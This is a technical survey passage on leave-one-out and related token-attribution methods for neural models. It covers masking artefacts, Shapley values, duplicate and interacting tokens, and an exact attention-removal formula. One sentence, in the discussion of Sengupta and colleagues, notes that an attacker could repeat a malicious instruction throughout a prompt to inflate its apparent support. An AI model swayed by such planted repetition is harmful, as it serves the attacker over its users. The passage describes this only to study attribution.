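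Odd inputs can also distort scores in the opposite direction. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same, a procedure they call input reduction. They estimated importance from gradients, which selected the same words as exact leave-one-out. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

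The models were pre-transformer systems for answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a picture. The reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words, and people could no longer do the tasks well with them. On the passage questions, people's score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. Crowd workers choosing between a reduced question and one with words removed at random split almost evenly.

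Feng and colleagues removed words one at a time from a question about where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl. The passage described both teams' practice sites, so a human reader can't answer the question without "Broncos", but removing that word first hardly changed the model's confidence. Leave-one-out would therefore give "Broncos" a low score, and Feng and colleagues argue that this score correctly reflects a fault in the model. They are more critical of how importance scores change as further words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single unimportant word was removed. You can't detect this instability from a score measured only on the full text.

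They attribute this to overconfidence, since nothing in training had led the models to give uncertain outputs on nonsense. Fine-tuning the models to give uncertain outputs on reduced inputs raised the average length of reduced questions about passages from 2.3 to 5.0 words without loss of accuracy. So the reduced inputs made somewhat more sense, though they were still short.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual form of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one fixed model, replacing a token clearly causes any drop in confidence that follows, but that the drop may reflect things users don't expect an explanation to depend on. Suppose someone trains BERT to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each rating by swapping the word for a mask token.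 Every score depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. That output comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings, so another training run could give different scores for the same words.

One experiment tested which operations produce the strangest inputs by removing 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measuring how far accuracy fell. It used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, each trained with ten random seeds on two datasets. Every operation removed the same tokens, so a larger fall suggested a stranger input. Accuracy fell least with blocked attention and the mask token. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention.

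Resampling's accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best operation, but this is weak evidence against it. A language model that fills in most of a review can easily write a fluent one with the opposite sentiment, and the classifier's output should then change. The ranking of the other four operations is more informative, at least for BERT-like models of that period and for removing many tokens at once. Leave-one-out removes only one token, which should do less damage.

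### Training models to read masks

Hase and colleagues also proposed a remedy, training the model on damaged texts. They doubled each batch by adding a copy of every input with most of its tokens removed. Accuracy on damaged inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of operation then made almost no difference. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Retraining also lowered the scores in the standard faithfulness tests. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the best set of tokens that a random search found had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with the ordinary model and 31.6 with the retrained one. Some of the ordinary model's score therefore probably came from its unfamiliarity with damaged text. But the two scores come from different models, so the difference between them does not measure how much of the first score came from that unfamiliarity.

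*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) developed this into a general recipe for RoBERTa. Half of each training batch stays intact, and each text in the other half is assigned a masking rate between 0 and 100%, which sets the share of its tokens that are masked. Across 16 datasets, performance on intact texts did not fall, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Models with ordinary fine-tuning could not handle heavy masking, and on fully masked texts they did worse than always guessing the most common class. Masked fine-tuning raised performance on those texts to the level of that guess, which is about the best possible with no words.

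They then ranked tokens with several attribution methods, masked them in that order and measured how much faster performance fell than under random masking. On film reviews, the area between the two performance curves was 51.6% for leave-one-out, 31.8% for Integrated Gradients and 12.2% for the size of the plain gradient. A direct search for the most damaging masking order reached 56.4%. On a synthetic reasoning task, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients both scored about 40%.

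These results are good evidence that leave-one-out works well when the model can handle masked inputs. The test also masks tokens, which favors masking-based methods, but masking is a reasonable definition of removal for such a model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not measure faithfulness without masked fine-tuning because they considered the test invalid for a model that can't handle masks, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Masked fine-tuning also requires control over training, so it can't be used to explain a model that someone else has already deployed.

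*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) moved the idea from fine-tuning to pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters and learns by restoring masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. The share of masked tokens varies at random from block to block, so the mask token comes to stand for "no information at this position". The team defines a token's attribution as the logit on the full text minus the logit with that token masked. They require the model to be trained on the kind of input that the comparison uses, and argue that standard next-token models don't meet this condition because nothing in their training represents an absent token.

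Steerling-8B computes the scores it displays with Integrated Gradients, not from these differences. Here, the method follows a path from the mask's embedding to the actual word's embedding. Only the two ends of that path were inputs during training. The vectors in between correspond to no token, so training with the mask supports the definition better than it supports the displayed scores.

### Natural replacements for generative models

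Most research on generative models uses models that were not trained with mask tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still replaces words with a mask token, turning "He is a green hand" into a sentence with a mask before "hand", and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. There is evidence that masking does not always avoid such artefacts.

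It comes from Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, who tested two versions of Google's small language model Gemma-2b. They had fine-tuned one for the task, while the other was the standard version trained to follow instructions. They altered the 10 to 50% of tokens with the highest attribution scores in film-review sentences, then checked how improbable the model found the altered text. An input counted as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. When leave-one-out scores chose the tokens, the shares were as follows:

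| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Words from an editor model | 0.9–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Mask token | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |

The mask token and blocked attention, the two best operations for BERT-like classifiers, did worse than deletion in the instruction-following model. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret because, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out, fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to odd style. The check may therefore have missed some strange inputs.

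Their solution is the editor in the first row, a second language model that they trained to fill gaps so that the text fits a given label. The editor rewrites the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest to try to flip the prediction, then the top 20%, and so on up to half the text. The fewer tokens it needs to rewrite, the better the attribution method. The methods' rankings were similar across different editors for both versions of Gemma. Across masks, deletions and the other simple operations, the rankings agreed poorly for the instruction-following model.

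On film-review sentences, flipping the fine-tuned model's label required changing about 35% of tokens when leave-one-out chose them, against 45% when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-following model, the figures were 41% and 45%, and no method consistently beat chance on news articles. An editor that aims to flip the label is useful for testing a ranking, but it does not estimate the effect of removing one particular word. It could also succeed by exploiting a shortcut in the model, a risk that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge.

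### Dropping image patches and correcting the output

For images, deleting patches works better than replacing them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and found that the predictions of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards labels such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". The network was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares, an effect they call missingness bias. Once a quarter of an image was black, most of the network's wrong labels were largely unrelated to the picture.

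A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but a vision transformer takes a set of patches and can run with some of them missing. Each remaining patch keeps its position vector, so its encoded location doesn't change. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches, the transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related label. Retraining on incomplete images considerably helped a ResNet, which is convolutional, but made little difference to the transformer.

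*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* uses this operation for plain leave-one-out. A 224 × 224 pixel image becomes 196 patches, so one map takes 197 runs. Comparing the scores inside and outside a box around the object shows whether the model relied on the background or on something like a watermark.

Experiments show that dropping patches works in these models, even though ordinary training doesn't include images with missing patches either. This may not carry over to language, because removing one word, such as "not", can change a sentence's meaning far more than removing one patch changes what a photograph shows. The nearest equivalent for text is blocked attention, which also keeps the positions, and the Gemma results show that it can fail badly.

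The newest remedy, from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), treats the bias as a shift in the outputs and corrects it there, without changing the input or the model. It replaces the logits z for a damaged input with Wz + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are chosen so that predictions on damaged inputs match the model's predictions on the intact ones. This needs only the logits, so it also works for models available only through an online service. Sridhar, Xue and Wong tested it on medical images, tables of patient data and, with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, medical exam questions in which a placeholder string replaced some of the words. For brain scans, it improved the sufficiency of two popular attribution methods.

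The correction is inherently risky because the fit counts every changed prediction as an error, even when the prediction changed because real evidence was removed. It also helps little with leave-one-out on long texts. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each removal rate, and for language they used steps of 10%. Removing one word from a 132-word review is a rate of 0.8%, so the closest correction is the one fitted to undamaged text.

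## Tokens that duplicate or depend on one another

Leave-one-out scores don't show what happens when two tokens are removed together, so they would not be easy to interpret even if the removal method were perfect. This matters most when two tokens carry the same evidence, or when one changes the meaning of the other. The two examples below assume that removal is flawless and that the model handles shortened texts as well as complete ones.

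### Two small examples

Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone is enough to convince the classifier:

| Words present | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| only "superb" | 0.90 |
| only "brilliant" | 0.90 |
| both | 0.92 |

Removing either word alone lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.90, so each word scores 0.02. Removing both lowers it by 0.82, to 0.10. Judged by these scores, each word looks unimportant, although the prediction depends almost entirely on the pair. Switching to log-odds hardly helps, because each word then scores 0.25 out of a total change of 4.64.

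In the phrase "not bad", the words depend on each other instead:

| Words present | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| only "not" | 0.40 |
| only "bad" | 0.10 |
| both | 0.80 |

Here "not" scores 0.7 and "bad" scores 0.4. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that word alone, but the scores add up to 1.1, while the two words together raise the probability by only 0.3.

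The size of the discrepancy is the interaction between the two words:

I = f(both) − f(only the first) − f(only the second) + f(neither)

The interaction term I is −0.78 for the duplicates and 0.80 for "not bad". The two leave-one-out scores always add up to the total change plus I, so their sum is less than the total change for duplicates and greater than it for words that work together.

The same thing happens with units larger than words. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores individual language-model agents in a team. When every agent has a clone, leave-one-out fails because the clone still supplies whatever the removed agent contributed.

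### Shapley values

The best-known remedy comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of a popular explanation method called SHAP. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

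φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other tokens, and f(S) is the output when only those tokens are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i. With two tokens there are only two orders:

| Token | Change when added first | Change when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
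| "brilliant" | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| "not" | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| "bad" | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

A token's leave-one-out score is the change when that token is added last. In a text of n tokens, this score has a weight of 1/n in the average, which is less than 1% for a 132-word review.

Shapley values always add up to the total change, which is 0.82 for the duplicates and 0.30 for "not bad". Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also define a second property, consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a token's effect grows or stays the same in every context, the token's score must not fall. Shapley values are the only scores with both properties among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of token effects and give absent tokens no credit.

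However, a Shapley value does not predict the result of any particular edit. "Superb" gets 0.41, but deleting it changes the probability by only 0.02. "Bad" gets zero, as would a word that never has any effect, but deleting it would halve the probability. Its value is zero because its effects of −0.40 and 0.40 cancel out.

Another drawback is the number of model runs. Exact values require the output for every subset of tokens, which means 256 runs for the eight-token review and about 5 × 10³⁹ for one of 132 tokens. In practice, analysts sample some of the orders or fit a weighted regression to sampled subsets. *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) still ruled out SHAP for large language models because it would have taken several hundred thousand runs. Scoring whole documents reduces the number of pieces, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*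 (2026) finds exact values feasible only for small numbers of documents.

Most of those runs use very unnatural inputs. A token is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so about half of the comparisons use texts that lack more than half of their tokens. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, so they define f(S) as the model's expected output given the tokens in S. The usual shortcuts for estimating this expectation assume that the inputs are independent, but words in a sentence aren't. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* calls the assumption unrealistic for retrieved documents too, since documents that answer the same query tend to overlap.

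The method of Shrikumar and colleagues also divides credit between duplicates, but does so with a reference input instead of many subsets.

### Removing copies and searching for combinations

The most direct way to measure a group's effect is to remove the whole group, which gives the correct 0.82 for "superb" and "brilliant". But choosing the groups is difficult, because a 132-word review has 8,646 pairs of words and far more groups of three or four.

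Sometimes the duplicates are easy to identify. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long documents in which, for example, a sentence repeats a number from a chart. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions asked for a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the correct source. They then gave four models six pages containing a fact and at least one copy of it. They covered up either the marked location or every known copy, and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct:

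| Model | Marked location covered | All copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

For 41 to 56% of the answers, covering the marked location made no difference but covering every copy made the answer wrong. Random masks of the same area had much less effect. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model. GPT-6.1 Sol and InternVL3 also answered too many control questions correctly with the only known source covered, often because the fact was still visible elsewhere.

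Finding the copies automatically is harder. Yuan and colleagues used a model to search for other passages that stated the same fact, and it found roughly half of the pages with copies. Covering the copies it found still had 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated copies, partly because only copies among the six pages mattered.

They also ran ContextCite, the linear method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, on the same inputs with the text-only model. When the fact had copies, the marked block scored about a third of what it scored without them. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would. ContextCite removes many passages at once, so some of its runs leave out every copy, and it divides the credit among the copies. This split is closer to the Shapley values than to the leave-one-out scores.

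When words work together, it may not be obvious which ones to remove as a group. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a DistilBERT classifier (a smaller version of BERT) rates as positive. Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". The paper's method, also called SPEX, gives a positive score to the combination of the two words.

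SPEX writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of tokens. For two tokens, the term for the pair is a quarter of the interaction I. The method assumes that only a few terms are large and that most of these involve fewer than five tokens. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which tokens to mask, so it can find the large terms without testing every group. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. It reconstructed the model's output on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than single-token scores did.

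This still takes well over 10,000 runs for a 132-word review at the published settings. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs about a tenth as many runs for similar accuracy. It also reports that researchers find the resulting combinations of words hard to interpret. Both methods rely on heavily masked texts, so they have the same out-of-distribution problem as Shapley values.

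### Varying the surrounding words

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) use phrases as their groups in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. They consider a negative review that contains "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the review less negative, so leave-one-out treats it as a negative word. Shapley values divide the phrase's score between its two words. The reader can't see from either method's scores that "not" has reversed the meaning of "interesting".

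Their solution is to score each word and phrase independently of its immediate context, so that a phrase's score can be compared with those of its parts. The method, Sampling and Occlusion, works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes 20 replacements for the ten words around the phrase.
2. For each replacement, the classifier scores the text once with the phrase and once with padding in its place.
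3. The average difference is the phrase's score.

As a formula, with K samples and s for the classifier's score:

φ(p) = (1/K) Σₖ [s(p in context k) − s(padding in context k)]

Sampling and Occlusion varies the context around a phrase, whereas the resampling methods in the previous section keep the context and vary the word. Sampling and Occlusion takes 40 runs per phrase, compared with one for leave-one-out.

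In the first example, "superb" would probably get a high score, because most of the sampled contexts would not contain "brilliant". In the second, "bad" would probably score as negative and "not bad" as positive. Duplicates that are more than a few words apart remain a problem. Jin and colleagues suggest that combining the method with Shapley values might help when evidence outside the sampled region already determines the prediction.

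For BERT, they compared the scores with two references. One was the weights of a simple linear classifier, which show how positive or negative each word generally is. The other was human ratings of phrases. The table gives the correlations:

| Test | Plain occlusion | Sampling and Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Words, film reviews | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Phrases, film reviews | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Words, Yelp reviews | 0.38 | 0.70 |
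| Words, relations between people and organizations | 0.76 | 0.80 |

These are large gains on reviews, but the tests favour context-independent scores. A linear classifier gives "bad" the same weight in every sentence, so a method that correctly reported the word's positive effect in "not bad" would score lower. The human ratings measure how plausible the scores seem rather than how faithful they are to the model. The method is therefore good for studying how a model combines words, but less suitable for finding which words were necessary for a particular prediction.

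### Suppressing a token and its neighbours

AtMan, the method of Deiseroth and colleagues, uses the embedding space to identify duplicates. They developed it mainly for models that process both images and text, because an object in a photograph usually covers several patches and hiding only one has little effect.

The method runs the model once for each token i. In every layer, it multiplies the attention match scores of each token k by

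1 − 0.9 · sᵢₖ

where sᵢₖ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two tokens. Tokens with a similarity below 0.7 keep their original match scores. The token itself has a similarity of 1, so its match scores shrink to a tenth. The increase in the model's loss on the original answer is the attribution score. It takes one run per token, as in leave-one-out, but each run suppresses a whole neighbourhood.

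Suppression is much weaker than removal. In the earlier example with match scores of 2, 1 and 0, suppressing the first token reduces its score from 2 to 0.2 and its attention weight from 0.67 to 0.25. A token with a negative match score can gain weight, because multiplication raises the score towards zero. Deiseroth and colleagues tried subtracting from the match scores instead, but this worked slightly worse in combination with the neighbourhoods. Masking tokens completely also gave worse results.

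On reading-comprehension questions, 73.7% of AtMan's total score fell on the answer that annotators had marked in the text, against 72.7% for the best gradient-based method. On photographs, 65.5% fell on the labelled object, against 60.5%. Including the neighbours clearly improved the results for images, but Deiseroth and colleagues do not report the same comparison for text. Agreement with human labels is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The method can only help with duplicates, because tokens that depend on one another, such as "not" and "bad", can have different functions, and there is no reason to expect them to have similar embeddings.

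### Learned masks and the problem of hindsight

Another approach is to look for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the prediction. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, argue that this can be misleading even when the search is exact, because a token that can be dropped was not necessarily ignored by the model. They call the mistaken inference hindsight bias.

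They demonstrate this with a small recurrent network that predicts whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. The smallest sufficient set is always a single digit, such as one 8. But the network is more than 99% accurate, so it must be counting both 8s and 1s. Leave-one-out has a similar problem here. If a sequence contains five 8s and two 1s, removing any one digit leaves the answer unchanged, so every score may be close to zero.

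Their method, DiffMask, trains small classifiers to decide which tokens to drop. Each classifier reads the model's hidden states up to a certain layer. DiffMask replaces the dropped tokens with a learned vector b and runs the model again:

x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

zᵢ is 1 if token i is kept and 0 if it is removed. Training minimizes the number of tokens kept, subject to the new output staying within a fixed distance of the original. After training, a token's score is its probability of being kept.

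The classifiers learn one rule for the whole dataset, so they cannot search each text for a set of tokens that happens to work. They also receive only what the model has computed so far. In the counting task, DiffMask gave equal scores to all the 8s and 1s and almost none to the other digits. Its attributions to the hidden states had a divergence of 0.00 from the known solution, compared with 0.27 for exact search.

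De Cao and colleagues then applied DiffMask to a large BERT model answering the question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Exact search kept little more than the answer and dropped the question. DiffMask kept the words of the question, the word for practising in both sentences and all the possible answers. It dropped the other team's site and both hotels only in later layers, and one hotel survived until somewhere between layers 13 and 16 of 24. When they fitted a separate mask to each text instead of sharing the training across texts, the results again looked like those of exact search, which supports their explanation of why the method works.

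The evidence from real text consists mostly of examples, since nobody knows the true explanation for BERT's answer. Masking 46% of the input tokens left a sentiment model's performance unchanged, which shows that those tokens were unnecessary. The model may not have used all the remaining tokens either, since DiffMask may keep a token only because its classifiers never learned to drop it. DiffMask's scores also don't measure a change in probability. If "superb" and "brilliant" are interchangeable, the training objective allows DiffMask to drop either one and doesn't determine which.

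### Facts the model already knows

A text can also duplicate information stored in the model's weights, and editing the text can't remove that copy. Suppose a user asks whether a command works in an older version of a programming library, and the prompt includes the relevant manual page. If the model learned the answer in training, deleting the page changes its output very little, so the page scores near zero even though it supports the answer.

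*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, from July 2026, tested this by teaching models the facts in advance. The researchers fine-tuned three language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on cybersecurity documents, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. They then built a context of six passages for each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, with three passages from the training documents and three from documents left out of fine-tuning.

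The models did learn the material. Without any passages, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. The researchers compared the scores from four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning, with these results:

- **Rankings.** The agreement between a method's rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most.
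- **Size of the scores.** Scores shifted lower for the three methods based on the response's log-probability, including AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out. They changed only slightly for TokenShapley, which uses hidden states.
- **Source of the knowledge.** The researchers also used the scores to predict whether a passage came from the training documents. The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%.

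They regard the change in rankings as a failure because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. But the passage then affects the model's output less, so its score should be lower. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the facts. The result on sources is more useful in practice. A passage can score low because it is irrelevant or because the model already knows its content, and the score alone does not show which. A quick check is to run the question without any context. If the answer remains highly probable, low scores are little evidence of whether the passages were relevant.

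*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's hidden states to predict whether a name in the output came from the prompt or from memory. The two cases become easier to separate in the middle and upper layers. The classifier identifies the kind of source but does not score each passage.

### When a low score is the right answer

Some researchers think that duplicates should score near zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) imagine someone asking three people for directions to a café. The first says to turn left, the second repeats this and the third says to turn right. The person who asked turns left. Crediting both people who said "left" could give the impression that two independent sources were necessary. Similarly, an attacker who repeated a malicious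 instruction throughout a prompt could make it seem better supported than it was.

They propose scoring each passage by its conditional mutual information with the output, which is the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the context provides. In the café example, they want the first speaker to get the credit and the second to get almost none. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero, so nobody gets credit for the left turn. Leave-one-out has the same limitation. Its scores correctly show that neither "superb" nor "brilliant" was needed, and an analyst shortening a prompt can safely delete either one, but not both.

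Two words can both score low even when the output depends on what they have in common. For documents, Yuan and colleagues distinguish removing one passage, which tests whether that passage was necessary, from removing every copy of a fact, which tests whether the answer depended on the fact. Neither test can show which copy the model used, because the output may be the same whichever one it was.

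## The exact effect of removing one token from an attention head

Duplicate words can both have low leave-one-out scores because each makes up for the loss of the other. The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside a single attention head. A short formula describes it by giving the exact change in the head's output when one token is removed. The formula uses only the attention weights and value vectors the head has already computed, so it doesn't require a second run of the model.

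### The removal identity

Take one head at one position. It gives each token j an attention weight aⱼ (the αᵢⱼ of the earlier formula), these weights sum to one, and the output is

o = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

Now suppose that the head can no longer attend to token j, while all queries, keys and values stay as they were. Token j's exponential drops out of the sum in the softmax, which leaves 1 − aⱼ of the original sum. Every other weight aᵢ therefore grows to aᵢ / (1 − aⱼ). Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, prove this step as part of a method for deciding which tokens a language model can forget. (Their theorem prints the denominator as 1 − αᵢ, but the proof has the right subscript.) The new output is

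o₋ⱼ = (o − aⱼvⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

and subtracting the old output gives the removal identity:

o₋ⱼ − o = [aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ)] (o − vⱼ)

Leave-one-out scores subtract in the other direction, so they correspond to the same vector with its sign reversed.

There is a second way to write the change. The vector o₋ⱼ is the weighted average of the remaining tokens' values, and the original output mixes that average with vⱼ in the proportions 1 − aⱼ and aⱼ. It follows that

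o₋ⱼ − o = aⱼ (o₋ⱼ − vⱼ)

The effect of removing a token therefore grows with how much the head attends to it and how far its value is from the average of the rest. If its value equals that average, removing it doesn't change the head's output, however much attention it gets.

The second form also shows that the first stays finite as aⱼ approaches 1. The fraction aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ) grows without limit, but the output approaches vⱼ at the same time, so the product stays finite. The identity fails only when aⱼ is exactly 1 and no other token remains to average. This happens at the first position of a generative model, which can attend only to itself. Rounding can also cause problems when aⱼ is very close to 1, and *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent them.

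### Three tokens and a zero

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are single numbers instead of vectors. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the values are 2, 0 and −1, so the output is 0.8.

| Token | Weight | Value | Output without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 2 | −0.40 | −1.20 |
| second | 0.3 | 0 | 1.14 | +0.34 |
| third | 0.2 | −1 | 1.25 | +0.45 |

The second token adds nothing to the output, since its value is zero. Removing it still raises the output, because its attention shifts to the other two tokens, whose weights grow from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.71 and 0.29. Setting the token's value to zero without changing the attention weights would leave the output the same.

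Similar tokens are common in real models. Many generative models put much of their attention on the first token of a text, although its value vector is short and its content hardly matters. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the sink, removing the sink more than triples every other weight.

### Plain averages and groups of tokens

The simplest case is mean pooling, in which every token has the weight 1/n and the output is the plain average v̄. The identity becomes

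v̄₋ⱼ − v̄ = (v̄ − vⱼ) / (n − 1)

so the tokens farthest from the average have the largest effects. With the three values above, the average is 0.33 and the changes are −0.83, +0.17 and +0.67. For a classifier that averages fixed word vectors and applies a linear layer, this gives the exact leave-one-out score on the logit, because no word's vector depends on the other words. It isn't exact for a transformer that averages its final hidden states, since those states would themselves change. Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, derive the same formula for a different purpose. They want to know which token a model can safely forget when they have no idea where it will attend next, and equal weights are the most neutral guess.

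The identity extends to groups. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, show that removing a set J of tokens changes the output by

o₋J − o = Σ aⱼ(o − vⱼ) / (1 − A), with the sum over the tokens in J

where A is the set's total attention weight. The change from removing a group is generally not the sum of the separate changes, because the denominator is different. Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" each have a weight of 0.4 and a value of 1, and that the rest of the review has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0. The output is 0.8. Removing either word lowers it by only 0.13, because most of the freed attention goes to the other. Removing both lowers it by 0.8, to zero.

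### Attention weights and other stand-ins

Attention weights are easy to read and look like importance scores, so many people have used them that way. The best-known early challenge was *Attention Is Not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). It compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores in recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, and found generally weak agreement. It also found that very different attention weights could often produce almost the same prediction. The identity explains part of the weak agreement, since two tokens with equal weights have different effects if their values differ. A recurrent network also mixes the words before the attention layer, so removing one word changes the vectors of the others.

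A small attention weight doesn't guarantee a small effect either. Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, measured this for groups of tokens in LLaMA-3-8B by keeping 128 of 4,096 tokens, chosen by accumulated attention, and comparing the heads' outputs before and after removing the rest. The removed tokens had received less than 8% of the attention on average, but the output vectors changed by more than 20% of their length, and by more than 60% in some of the earliest layers. The average value vector of the removed tokens was nearly perpendicular to that of the kept tokens, and a sum of attention weights doesn't measure this difference in direction.

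One common correction multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector, aⱼ‖vⱼ‖. A more recent one also takes direction into account. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define a token's contribution to a head as

cⱼ = aⱼ (vⱼ · o) / ‖o‖²

where vⱼ and o have already passed through the head's part of the layer's output matrix. This is the share of the output, measured along its own direction, that the token supplies. The shares sum to one, and a negative share means that the token pulls against the output. In the three-token example, the scores are as follows:

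| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length of value | Contribution weight | Change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | −1.20 |
| second | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.34 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.25 | +0.45 |

Attention weight alone ranks the second token above the third, but removing the third has a larger effect. The other two scores rank these tokens correctly here, but they score the second token as zero.

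Contribution weights and removal answer different questions. A contribution weight describes how the output adds up with the attention weights as they are. Removal also redistributes attention, and a little algebra connects the two. The share of the output that disappears on removal, again measured along its original direction, is

(cⱼ − aⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

For the first token this is 1.5, so the output loses more than its whole length and changes sign. For the other two it is negative, so the output grows. Removing a token therefore shrinks the output only if its contribution weight exceeds its attention weight. If all tokens have the same value vector, the two weights are equal for every token, and removing any one token has no effect.

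The gap between attention and contribution weight is large for attention sinks. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but had an average contribution weight of only 0.142. (The paper prints identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error.) These averages pool many heads, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that removing the sink would often make a head's output vector longer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found that sinks' value vectors tend to point away from those of the other tokens, and that shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero steadily worsened the model's predictions.

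For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying them by the relative length of the value vector raised this to 58%, and multiplying them instead by the value vector's alignment with the output raised it to 83%. Alignment therefore accounts for most of the variance that attention weights leave unexplained, at least under this definition of contribution.

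Cunningham and Muça Cirone then tested faithfulness on four language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. They set the value vectors of high-scoring or low-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Contribution weights gave the best rankings and raw attention the worst. This is good evidence against raw attention, but the design favours contribution weights. It sets values to zero without redistributing attention, which is close to what a contribution weight describes, and it leaves the removal identity out of the comparison.

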